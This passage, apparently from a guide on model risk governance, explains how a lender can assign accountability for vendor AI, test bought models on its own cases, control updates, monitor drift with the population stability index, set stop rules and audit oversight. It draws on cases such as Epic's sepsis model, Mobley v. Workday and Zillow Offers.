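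In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that arrangements like this weaken accountability even when everyone acts in good faith. The outcome depends on several organizations working together, so no single one controls it. Each can also see only part of the chain, up to a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The lender knows its software supplier and may know which language model the supplier uses, but it probably doesn't know who labeled the training data. If the supplier switches to a cheaper model, the lender may learn of it only from its customers.

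Engineers further up the supply chain often don't think accountability is their job. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines weren't theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power to act on them. They tended to assign this work to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Dividing software into modules encourages this, because a module is useful when its builder doesn't need to know where it will be used.

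A general-purpose model's developer can't test every use, so that attitude is partly sensible. It becomes a problem when the buyer assumes that the developer's testing covers the buyer's own use. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, but a buyer can easily find out whether a provider holds it by asking, in writing, which tests the provider expects its customers to run.

### Naming one person inside the company

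British financial firms have a legal reason to decide who is accountable for models they buy from other companies. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can hold named senior managers personally responsible for failures in their areas. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to assign clear responsibility for approving uses of AI, managing model and data risks, overseeing third-party AI services, and keeping operations running when something fails.

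In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had a person accountable for their AI framework, but most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

The lender could make the product manager for complaints the model's owner and the head of customer service the accountable executive. The purchasing department negotiates the contract but should not own the model, because it will never see the letters. The owner also needs to receive the provider's messages. Notices of a new version often go to whoever opened the account, and if that was an engineer who left last year, nobody will read them. Sending them to a shared mailbox that two people check would prevent this.

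The FCA gave firms further guidance on October 19, 2026 in *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practices from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI testing programs. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says the guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It helps firms apply existing rules, because the FCA has long declined to write AI-specific ones. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA sees a risk in relying too heavily on these providers.

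Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA, after talking to about 140 firms in 2025, called it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own approach to risk.

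### Provider and deployer duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name counts as a provider, even if another company developed the system for it. Most of the duties concern high-risk uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy and screening job applicants.

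| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test the system and complete a conformity assessment | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it; in some cases, including credit scoring, assess the effects on people's rights |
| Information | Write instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Follow the instructions; tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |
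| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| In use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| Records | Keep technical documentation | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

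A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that the new use is high-risk. Suppose an EU lender's staff began asking the complaints model which loan applicants seemed reliable. Judging creditworthiness is a high-risk use, unlike drafting letters, so the lender would become the provider of a credit-scoring system. It would take on all the duties in the middle column, even though it had never trained a model. The original provider would normally have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Deployers therefore have a strong practical reason to list forbidden uses in the model inventory.

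The lender's own scoring model is simpler. The lender built it and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build systems on their models. A lender that builds its own complaints software around a language model can ask the developer for that documentation now, but a lender that buys a finished package has to ask the software company for it.

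### Court rulings on vendors and their customers

A US lawsuit over hiring software is testing whether a vendor shares its customers' liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems employers had bought from the software company Workday. Every employer turned him down, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

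In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, if employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday, it could be liable for how it did so. The judge distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which only carries out what a person has decided. In May 2025, the judge also let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said in a filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

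These rulings determined which claims could go forward, not whether the software discriminated. They still matter to buyers because an agent's liability does not replace that of the company it acts for. An employer that used such a tool could be sued along with its vendor.

A company can't shift responsibility to the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a chatbot's false statement that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay the difference in fare, about 650 Canadian dollars, even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the airline's website. The decision does not bind other courts, but a lender that sent a false promise of a refund would be in much the same position.

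### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported in its documentation that the model worked well, but there was little independent evidence until Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

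Researchers compared the scores the model had calculated with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

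They also counted the alerts that the model would produce at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 ÷ 2,552). Only 12% of its alerts were correct (843 ÷ 6,971), so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and doctors had already acted in the other cases.

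Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and not allowed for the analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. It also pointed out that customers could see the model's formula and inputs. The reply has some merit, since a hospital could have chosen a different cut-off to catch more cases or reduce false alarms. But changing the cut-off can't do both, and it doesn't change the AUC. The study covered one medical center, and its definition of sepsis differed from Epic's, which explains part of the gap.

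In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before use. The 2021 results therefore do not apply to the later version, which needs its own validation at each hospital.

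The use of antibiotic orders illustrates a risk for any buyer. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using the records of about 77,000 hospitalized adults. The original model's AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they included only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model performed about as well as chance.

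Epic's original model used a form of regression, which is far easier to interpret than a neural network. The hospitals' main problem was a lack of evidence from their own wards, and explaining the formula would not have supplied it.

### Information to request before buying

Published documents are unlikely to help buyers much. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also made the criteria more demanding. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

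If a developer has refused to publish a description of its training data, a small lender is unlikely to obtain one. The lender should concentrate on questions whose answers would change what it does.

| Question for the provider | A useful answer | What the lender can do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the underlying model, and which version is running? | A named developer and a dated version | Assume that the model may change on any day and check a sample of drafts every week |
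| How has it performed on this kind of task? | Error counts, the number of cases and a definition of an error | Rely only on its own tests |
| Which uses do you advise against? | A specific list, with reasons | Allow only the use it has tested |
| What happens to our customers' letters? | Where the provider stores them, for how long, and whether it trains on them | Remove names and account numbers first, or keep the letters away from the model |
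| What has gone wrong for other customers? | Dates, causes and repairs | Ask the other customers |

If the provider is vague about all five, the lender has learned something about how it will behave after an incident.

### Testing a vendor's model on the buyer's own cases

The lender should apply the same tests and limits to a model it buys as to one it builds. It should run the tests itself on its own cases, because even an honest vendor's figures may not hold for them.

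Suppose a vendor offers the lender a fraud model that catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The vendor tested it on 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. The model flagged 800 fraudulent applications and 450 honest ones, so 64% of its alerts were right. At the lender, only 100 of every 10,000 applications are fraudulent. With the same error rates, the model would flag 80 fraudulent applications and 495 honest ones. Only 14% of its alerts would be right, and investigators would probably soon start to ignore the alerts.

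The lender could find this out without harming anyone by having the fraud model score every application for three months while staff investigate as usual and nobody acts on the scores. It would also need to investigate some applications at random to find frauds that both the staff and the model missed. The Michigan researchers could compare scores with outcomes because the hospital kept records of both, so the lender should save every score with the time the model produced it. It can then count only the alerts that came before an investigator became suspicious.

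The contract needs to give the lender the right to run such tests. Some software licenses forbid customers from publishing performance results, so the contract should at least let the lender share them with its auditors, its regulator and other customers.

### Contract terms on changes, incidents and audit

Suppliers increasingly use AI to provide services that customers did not buy as AI, such as payroll or debt collection. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends grading these uses by risk, from incidental use to agents that act on their own, and asking for stronger commitments as the risk rises. According to the article, contractual commitments are necessary when the supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, because the customer can no longer assume that the checking is independent. It also recommends repeating the grading during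 the contract, because suppliers change how they work.

What the company oversees depends on what it is buying. Where AI is only one of a supplier's tools, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons expects customers to concentrate on the service's behavior and results rather than assess the AI product. A lender, for example, doesn't need to validate the software that a debt collector uses to schedule calls, but it does need to know how often the collector calls the wrong person. Pinsent Masons also recommends securing ways to oversee a supplier outside formal audits. A monthly file of errors will usually be more informative to the lender than the right to visit the supplier's offices once a year.

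For the complaints model, the lender should ask for at least these terms:

- The provider gives 60 days' notice before it changes the model, the company that supplies it or the way it stores data. The old version stays available during that time.
- The provider reports serious faults within two working days, including faults that first appeared at another customer.
- The lender can obtain the logs of its own letters and drafts, and can show them to auditors and regulators.
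- The provider doesn't train on customers' letters without written permission.
- The same terms apply to any company that the provider uses to deliver the service.

The lender should also compare the limit on the provider's liability with a plausible loss. Suppose the contract caps damages at one year's fees of 40,000. If a faulty update caused serious errors in 1% of the year's 12,000 letters and staff missed them, 120 customers would receive incorrect letters. At 600 each, the errors would cost 72,000, and the lender would bear 32,000 of that even if it recovered the full 40,000 from the provider. A higher cap would reduce the lender's loss but would not prevent customers from receiving incorrect letters.

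### Controlling updates

An update that improves a model overall can still break a process that a customer has built around it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put extra formatting marks around its code, which a person would have ignored but a computer could not run, so the drop did not necessarily mean that it had become worse at programming. Both versions are long out of date, but current models can change in the same way. If the lender's software looks for the words "refund approved" in a draft, and a new version of the model writes "we have agreed to your refund" instead, the software could send the letter to the wrong team.

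Many developers let customers choose a dated version of a model that stays the same until the developer retires it. A general product name may refer to whichever version is newest, so the lender should use a dated version and check that its software supplier does too. The lender should also store its standing instructions and settings with the version number, because changing either can alter the drafts as much as changing the model.

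When a new version arrives, the lender can run the old and new versions on the same 500 past complaints and compare the remedies they offer before anyone reads the full text. Suppose the versions disagree in 40 cases, while two runs of the old version disagree in 12. The update has probably changed the outcome in about 28 cases beyond the usual variation, and staff can read all 40 disagreements in an afternoon. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the lender also has to repeat its acceptance tests on complaints it has not used before.

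The lender can then send one complaint in 20 to the new version for a month. At 1,000 complaints a month, that is 50 complaints, too few to measure how often a rare error occurs but enough to reveal a broken connection. Security repairs are an exception, because delaying one for two months may be more dangerous than accepting it untested. The lender could install the repair at once and have staff read every draft closely until the tests are complete.

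### Preparing to leave a provider

A right to end the contract is of little use to a company that can't work without the model. The lender handles about 48 complaints each working day. If each letter takes ten minutes longer without the model, the lender needs eight more staff hours a day, or roughly one more person. It can manage that if enough staff can still write a letter from scratch. It can test this by switching the model off for one day each quarter and counting the late letters. At least one of those days should be a busy one.

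Moving to another provider takes longer. The lender needs its logs, instructions and test complaints in a form it can take elsewhere, and it has to repeat the tests, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. A reserve provider may also depend on the same companies as the first. In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. The lender should ask both providers which model and cloud company they use.

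Wraight reports that the British Treasury has designated four companies, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, as critical third parties to the financial system. Regulators were due to start overseeing them directly in July 2026. The oversight covers only resilience, and financial firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures. It may make the lender's complaints model less likely to go offline, but it won't stop the model from promising refunds that customers are not due.

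### When the provider refuses

A small company may have to accept a provider's standard terms or go elsewhere. It still controls how it uses the outputs, and the less the provider will disclose, the less the company should let the model do without a person involved. If the lender's provider won't give notice of changes, the lender can limit the model to drafting letters, have staff check each one against the refund policy, and test 30 drafts every week. If these checks cost more than the drafts save, the lender loses money by using the model on these terms.

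Small buyers can also share the work. Ten lenders that use the same software could agree on one list of questions and send it through their trade association. The provider may answer the group even if it would ignore a single customer with 12,000 letters a year. If each lender tested 300 complaints and they combined the results, they would have the 3,000 cases that none could easily grade alone. The combined figure would only be reliable for a lender whose complaints and instructions resembled the others', so each should also check its own results.

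The lender could instead use a model that anyone can download. It could run the model on its own computers or through a hosting company, and the model would change only when the lender chose to change it. The lender would need people who can operate and secure the model, and might still know nothing about the training data. A company with one data scientist may be better off with a well-tested set of letter templates.

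Some refusals by a vendor should be enough to rule out a model. If the vendor of a model that decides who gets a loan won't let the lender test it on past applications, the lender has no sound basis for using it, however many other lenders have bought it. An executive who wants to use it anyway should have to record the refusal and accept the risk under their own name, as with any other failed test.

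## Monitoring a model in use and deciding when to stop it

An executive who approves a model relies on tests of past cases. Those tests become less informative about new cases as customers, staff and markets change.

### What can change after approval

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make the model less accurate. The inputs to a lender's model change if the lender starts advertising to students and gets younger applicants. Their relation to outcomes changes if interest rates rise and people with the same incomes and debts default more often than before.

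Sometimes a measurement changes although the risk it is meant to indicate does not. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats more than two credit inquiries in two months as a sign of risk. If a new credit company checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every customer gains an inquiry and looks riskier without being more likely to default.

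People also change how they use a model. Loan officers may stop questioning the score, and brokers may learn which answers improve it. The marketing team might start using the score to choose who receives offers. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests that a bank do further analysis and review its existing controls when it extends a model beyond its original use. Applicant data will not show this wider use, so the lender should also check which teams are looking up scores.

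Some signs of trouble appear on the first day and others take more than a year.

| Available | Scoring model | Complaints model |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Missing inputs; share of applicants in each risk band | Share of drafts that staff rewrite |
| Within three months | Missed first payments; how often loan officers overrule the score | Errors found when a second person rechecks letters; customers who write again |
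| After a year or more | Defaults compared with predictions, for each group of borrowers | Compensation paid because of wrong letters |
| Never | Whether refused applicants would have repaid | Errors that neither staff nor customers noticed |

Banks usually count borrowers as in default once they have missed three payments within 12 months, so a lender must wait about a year to check a prediction. Even then, small groups are hard to judge. If a model correctly estimates the risk at five defaults per 100 borrowers, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that eight or more in a group of 100 will default.

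### The population stability index

While they wait for defaults, banks check whether current applicants resemble the ones in the data used to build the model. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of applicants in band j when the data scientists built the model, pⱼ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the shares have not changed, the index is zero.

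Suppose 50% of the lender's applicants were originally in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Risk band | Then (q) | Now (p) | p − q | ln(p ÷ q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

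Banks customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. At 0.06, the lender's dashboard would show green even though the number of high-risk applicants has grown by half, from 40,000 a year to 60,000. If the lender refuses everyone in that band, it will turn away 20,000 more people a year. The index would not reach 0.1 until the high-risk share was about 33%.

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. Significance tests, however, can flag differences too small to matter when samples are very large.

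The index also doesn't show the direction of a change, so a move back from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20 would again give 0.063. It can miss slow changes if the lender compares each quarter with the one before. A high-risk share that grew by one percentage point a quarter would produce an index of about 0.001 every time, so the lender should always compare with the original data.

Averages can also hide changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs that shift at once, one making applicants look safer and the other riskier, so that the average predicted risk stays the same. The index would still be zero if borrowers in every band began to default twice as often, as long as each band kept the same share of borrowers.

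A dashboard should therefore show the number of people in each band next to the index, with the original number for comparison. The lender could also set a separate alert for any band whose share moves by five percentage points. That alert would have gone off here, and someone would have had to find out whether the applicants had changed or only the data about them.

### Stop rules

An alert is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The Federal Reserve lists adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model as possible responses to poor performance, but each takes time, and the lender has to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime. A stop rule settles this in advance by specifying what triggers a stop, who may stop the model without further approval, what replaces it, and what has to happen before it can be used again.

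The trigger balances false alarms against delay. The complaints model drafts about 1,000 letters a month, so the lender's limit of one serious error per 1,000 drafts allows about one serious error a month. Some months will have more by chance alone.

| Serious errors in a month that stop the model | False alarms if the true rate is still 0.1% | Chance of stopping within a month if the rate has risen to 0.5% |
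|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 3 a year | 96% |
| 3 | About 1 a year | 88% |
| 4 | About 1 every 4 years | 73% |

Three is a sensible choice for the lender, because staff can write letters from templates for a few days, so a false alarm does little harm. Some errors should stop the model the first time they happen, such as a draft that contains another customer's account details.

The manager on duty already has the authority to suspend the model, and the rule should require the manager to do so once the error count reaches three. Without that requirement, a manager who has to argue that the errors are serious may wait for a fourth. Executives should not hold false alarms against managers, or managers will soon raise fewer alarms, including valid ones.

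The scoring model is harder to replace. If a loan officer needs 20 minutes for each application, reviewing 550 applications a day by hand would take 183 hours, or about 24 officers working full time. The lender could go back to its previous scoring model, but that model was built on even older data, and whatever harmed the new model may have harmed the old one too. The lender should run the old model on current applications every month to check that it still works. It could also suspend the new model for only one group. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, two or three officers could decide those cases by hand.

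Before executives restart a model, they should have an explanation of what went wrong, a repaired version that has passed the original tests on new cases, and a list of customers still owed compensation. With an opaque model, staff may never find the cause. In that case, the lender can restart it for a narrower use, such as complaints that don't involve refunds, and lower the trigger for stopping it to two errors a month.

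### Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

The rule for the complaints model depends on staff noticing serious errors, and experiments give mixed evidence that they will.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. One group saw advice from a system trained for accuracy, which favored men and Germans, another saw advice from a system designed to be fair, and a third had no advice. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one (in 55% of cases, according to the researchers' conference summary), so their review did not prevent discrimination.

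Even a careful reviewer may miss bias, because a person who sees one reasonable-looking recommendation cannot tell that the system favors men across thousands of cases. A company has to look for such patterns in the combined results. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes, letting reviewers give reasons when they overrule a system, and showing them data on their own decisions.

Reviewers can also miss errors that are visible in a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were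 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The paper also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

The evidence that people defer too readily to automated advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this effect and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, which is encouraging for a lender with experienced loan officers. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and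 that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

Errors are also far rarer at the lender than in the mammogram experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If one draft in every 1,000 has a serious error, an employee who checks 12 drafts a day would see one about every four months. Staying alert for that long is probably harder, though the experiment did not test it. The lender can't use any of these studies to work out what share of errors its own employees will catch, so it should keep repeating its own test with planted errors.

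A failed check can make an error easier to see. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects in the agent's code that made a check fail, but they often missed those that caused no visible failure, while remaining highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed these defects. In earlier interviews, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

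The lender could therefore use a program that compares any refund mentioned in a draft letter with the customer's account and the refund policy, and blocks the letter if they don't match. This would expose the most expensive kind of mistake, though it would miss subtler ones.

### When the model can act

Staff can correct a bad draft before a customer sees it, but an agent that pays refunds may have sent the money before anyone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output is not enough, because the agent's actions can be costly or irreversible, and that advance testing cannot cover every sequence of actions. People therefore need to supervise an agent while it is working.

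Small risks add up over a long task. A 1% chance of a mistake at each step becomes about a 10% chance of at least one mistake over ten steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

That supervision can take a lot of work, and an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much. In another study that the paper cites, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For a company handling 12,000 complaints a year, that would mean about 1,150 more reviews.

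Stopping an agent also takes more than switching it off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns of mistakes that an agent stores and reuses, and of effects outside the system that remain after someone restores it. If the lender's agent had saved a wrong note about the refund policy, it could repeat the error after a restart. The lender would have to delete the note, cancel pending payments, withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and trace the refunds already paid.

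Limits are safer when they don't depend on anyone's attention. The payment system could refuse any refund above 200, hold the others overnight, and block the agent once its refunds reached 2,000 in a day. A fault that nobody noticed until Monday would cost at most 2,000 a day over the weekend.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell. The business, Zillow Offers, used the company's valuation software to help decide how much to bid. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, local agents and a team of experts in Seattle checked the prices at first, but Zillow later cut back these checks to make offers faster.

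In early 2021, home prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast. Its offers were too low to attract as many sellers as it wanted, so it raised them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. On October 18, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy more homes, saying it didn't have enough capacity to renovate them.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow's board decided to close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers. That day, Zillow (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff. Zillow's annual filing, *Form 10-K*, reported a full-year write-down of $407.9 million. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before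 tax that year.

People still disagree about whether to blame the model or the managers. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm struggled in an overheated market and that, according to analysts, the company believed its own inflated numbers. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included employees and competitors, blamed the way Zillow used its software rather than bad data or faulty code.

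Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that a program called "Project Ketchup", meant to help the company catch up with competitors, added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and human analysts had produced. The overlays allegedly raised offers by 4% to 8% on average. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized these allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). An employee quoted by Inman (2021) said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%, and that no one slowed the purchases.

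The alleged overlays of 4% to 8% came to roughly $16,000 to $31,000 a home, based on Zillow's average sale price of about $388,000 that year. Bloomberg Businessweek put the expected write-down at about $30,000 a home. But a forecast that overestimated resale prices could have caused a loss of the same size, so the similar amounts do not establish that the overlays were responsible.

The courts have not settled it either. The rulings that Zillow (2026) attached to its Supreme Court petition concern what the company told investors and whether they could sue as a group. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, as Bishop (2026) reported, Zillow agreed to pay the shareholders $212.5 million. A court must still approve the settlement.

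Both explanations may be partly right. Managers had a reason to overrule a model that had underestimated prices, and once they did, checking the model's accuracy no longer showed whether the offers were sound. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows overlays as one response to a model that has stopped performing as expected, but overlays need their own monitoring. The lender should store the model's score, any change a loan officer makes and the final decision separately, so it can later compare each with what the borrower did.

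Zillow also had warnings before it knew its losses. An executive told investors that the company wanted its result on each home to stay within 2% of its target, but in the second quarter the figure was 5.76%. The error was profitable, but it still meant something was wrong with the company's pricing, so a stop rule should apply to surprisingly good results as well as bad ones. The median time Zillow took to resell a home also rose, from about 50 days in March to 84 in October.

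### A one-page report for the board

A board report should include the figures that a green status light would hide. In the invented example below, borrowers defaulted only 6% more often than the scoring model predicted. But defaults among self-employed borrowers were 57% above the prediction, while other borrowers defaulted slightly less often than predicted. The report also lists what is still unknown and who has to find it out.

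| July to September | What the lender knows | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | Of 40,000 loans made a year ago, 1,060 defaulted; the model predicted 1,000 | The head of lending keeps the model in use for employees |
| | Of the 4,000 loans to self-employed borrowers, 220 defaulted; the model predicted 140 | Loan officers decide these applications by hand until the data scientists repair the model |
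| | 15,000 of 50,000 applicants were in the high-risk band; the original data would suggest 10,000 | The board decides in November whether the lender should keep refusing everyone in this band |
| | Staff found 5 serious errors in 3,000 complaint drafts; customers found 1 more | The head of customer service has compensated the customer |
| **Exceptions** | The manager on duty suspended the complaints model for six days in August, after the third serious error that month | Executives restarted it after new tests; the trigger is now two errors a month |
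| | Loan officers overruled 1% of scores, down from 12% in the first year, and caught only 31 of 50 errors planted in their work | The head of lending repeats the test in December |
| | The yearly validation of the fraud model is two months late | The chief risk officer stops its use on November 30 if it is still not done |
| **Unknowns** | Why there are more high-risk applicants | The data scientists check for a new broker or a change in the credit files by October 31 |
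| | How loans made in the past 12 months will turn out | The head of lending reports missed first payments every month |
| | Whether refused applicants would have repaid | Executives propose a small trial of loans to applicants just below the cut-off |

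## Auditing the oversight, including at the companies that build frontier AI

The people who report to the board on a model often want to keep using it. At the lender, the data scientists want their work to go live, the executives want the savings, and the validators who are supposed to object work for those executives. Schuett cites critics who found that second-line staff are often too close to the people making the profits, or lack the skills to challenge them. The board therefore needs someone outside management to check the reports it receives.

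### What internal audit adds

Internal auditors check whether validators, managers and monitoring staff followed the company's rules, and whether the results reached the board unchanged. They don't validate the model again.

Suppose a board report states that the complaints model made two serious errors in May, when three would have stopped it. An auditor pulls the original grading sheets and finds that the graders counted four, and that the product manager later reclassified two as minor. Each change came with a plausible reason and nobody lied, but everyone who looked at the changes wanted the model to keep running. An auditor with no stake in the result could find this using only the grading sheets and the definition of a serious error that the lender set before launch, without knowing how a language model works.

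Schuett (2024) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* how internal audit fits with the reports a board already gets. The chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that account. Directors who have a legal duty to maintain a working reporting system also need to know whether the system works.

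Auditors usually check a sample. If they trace 60 of the year's monitoring alerts and find a timely response to every one, up to about 5% of all the alerts (3 ÷ 60) could still have been answered late or not at all. They should draw the 60 at random from the monitoring software's own log, because a list supplied by management may leave out the embarrassing ones.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found that internal audits of information technology can improve security. These studies did not examine machine learning. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, so a link does not establish that the auditors caused the improvement.

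### The five stages of an algorithm audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" more broadly than Schuett does, to mean any audit by a dedicated team of the company's employees, whether or not that team reports to the board. The auditors compare the product with the principles the company has publicly adopted, such as fairness or privacy. Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

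Suppose the lender wants to let its complaints model pay refunds of up to 200 without approval.

During **scoping**, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, and look for similar products elsewhere that have gone wrong. They hardly examine the system itself. At the lender, they might ask whether customers who write poor English would get smaller refunds.

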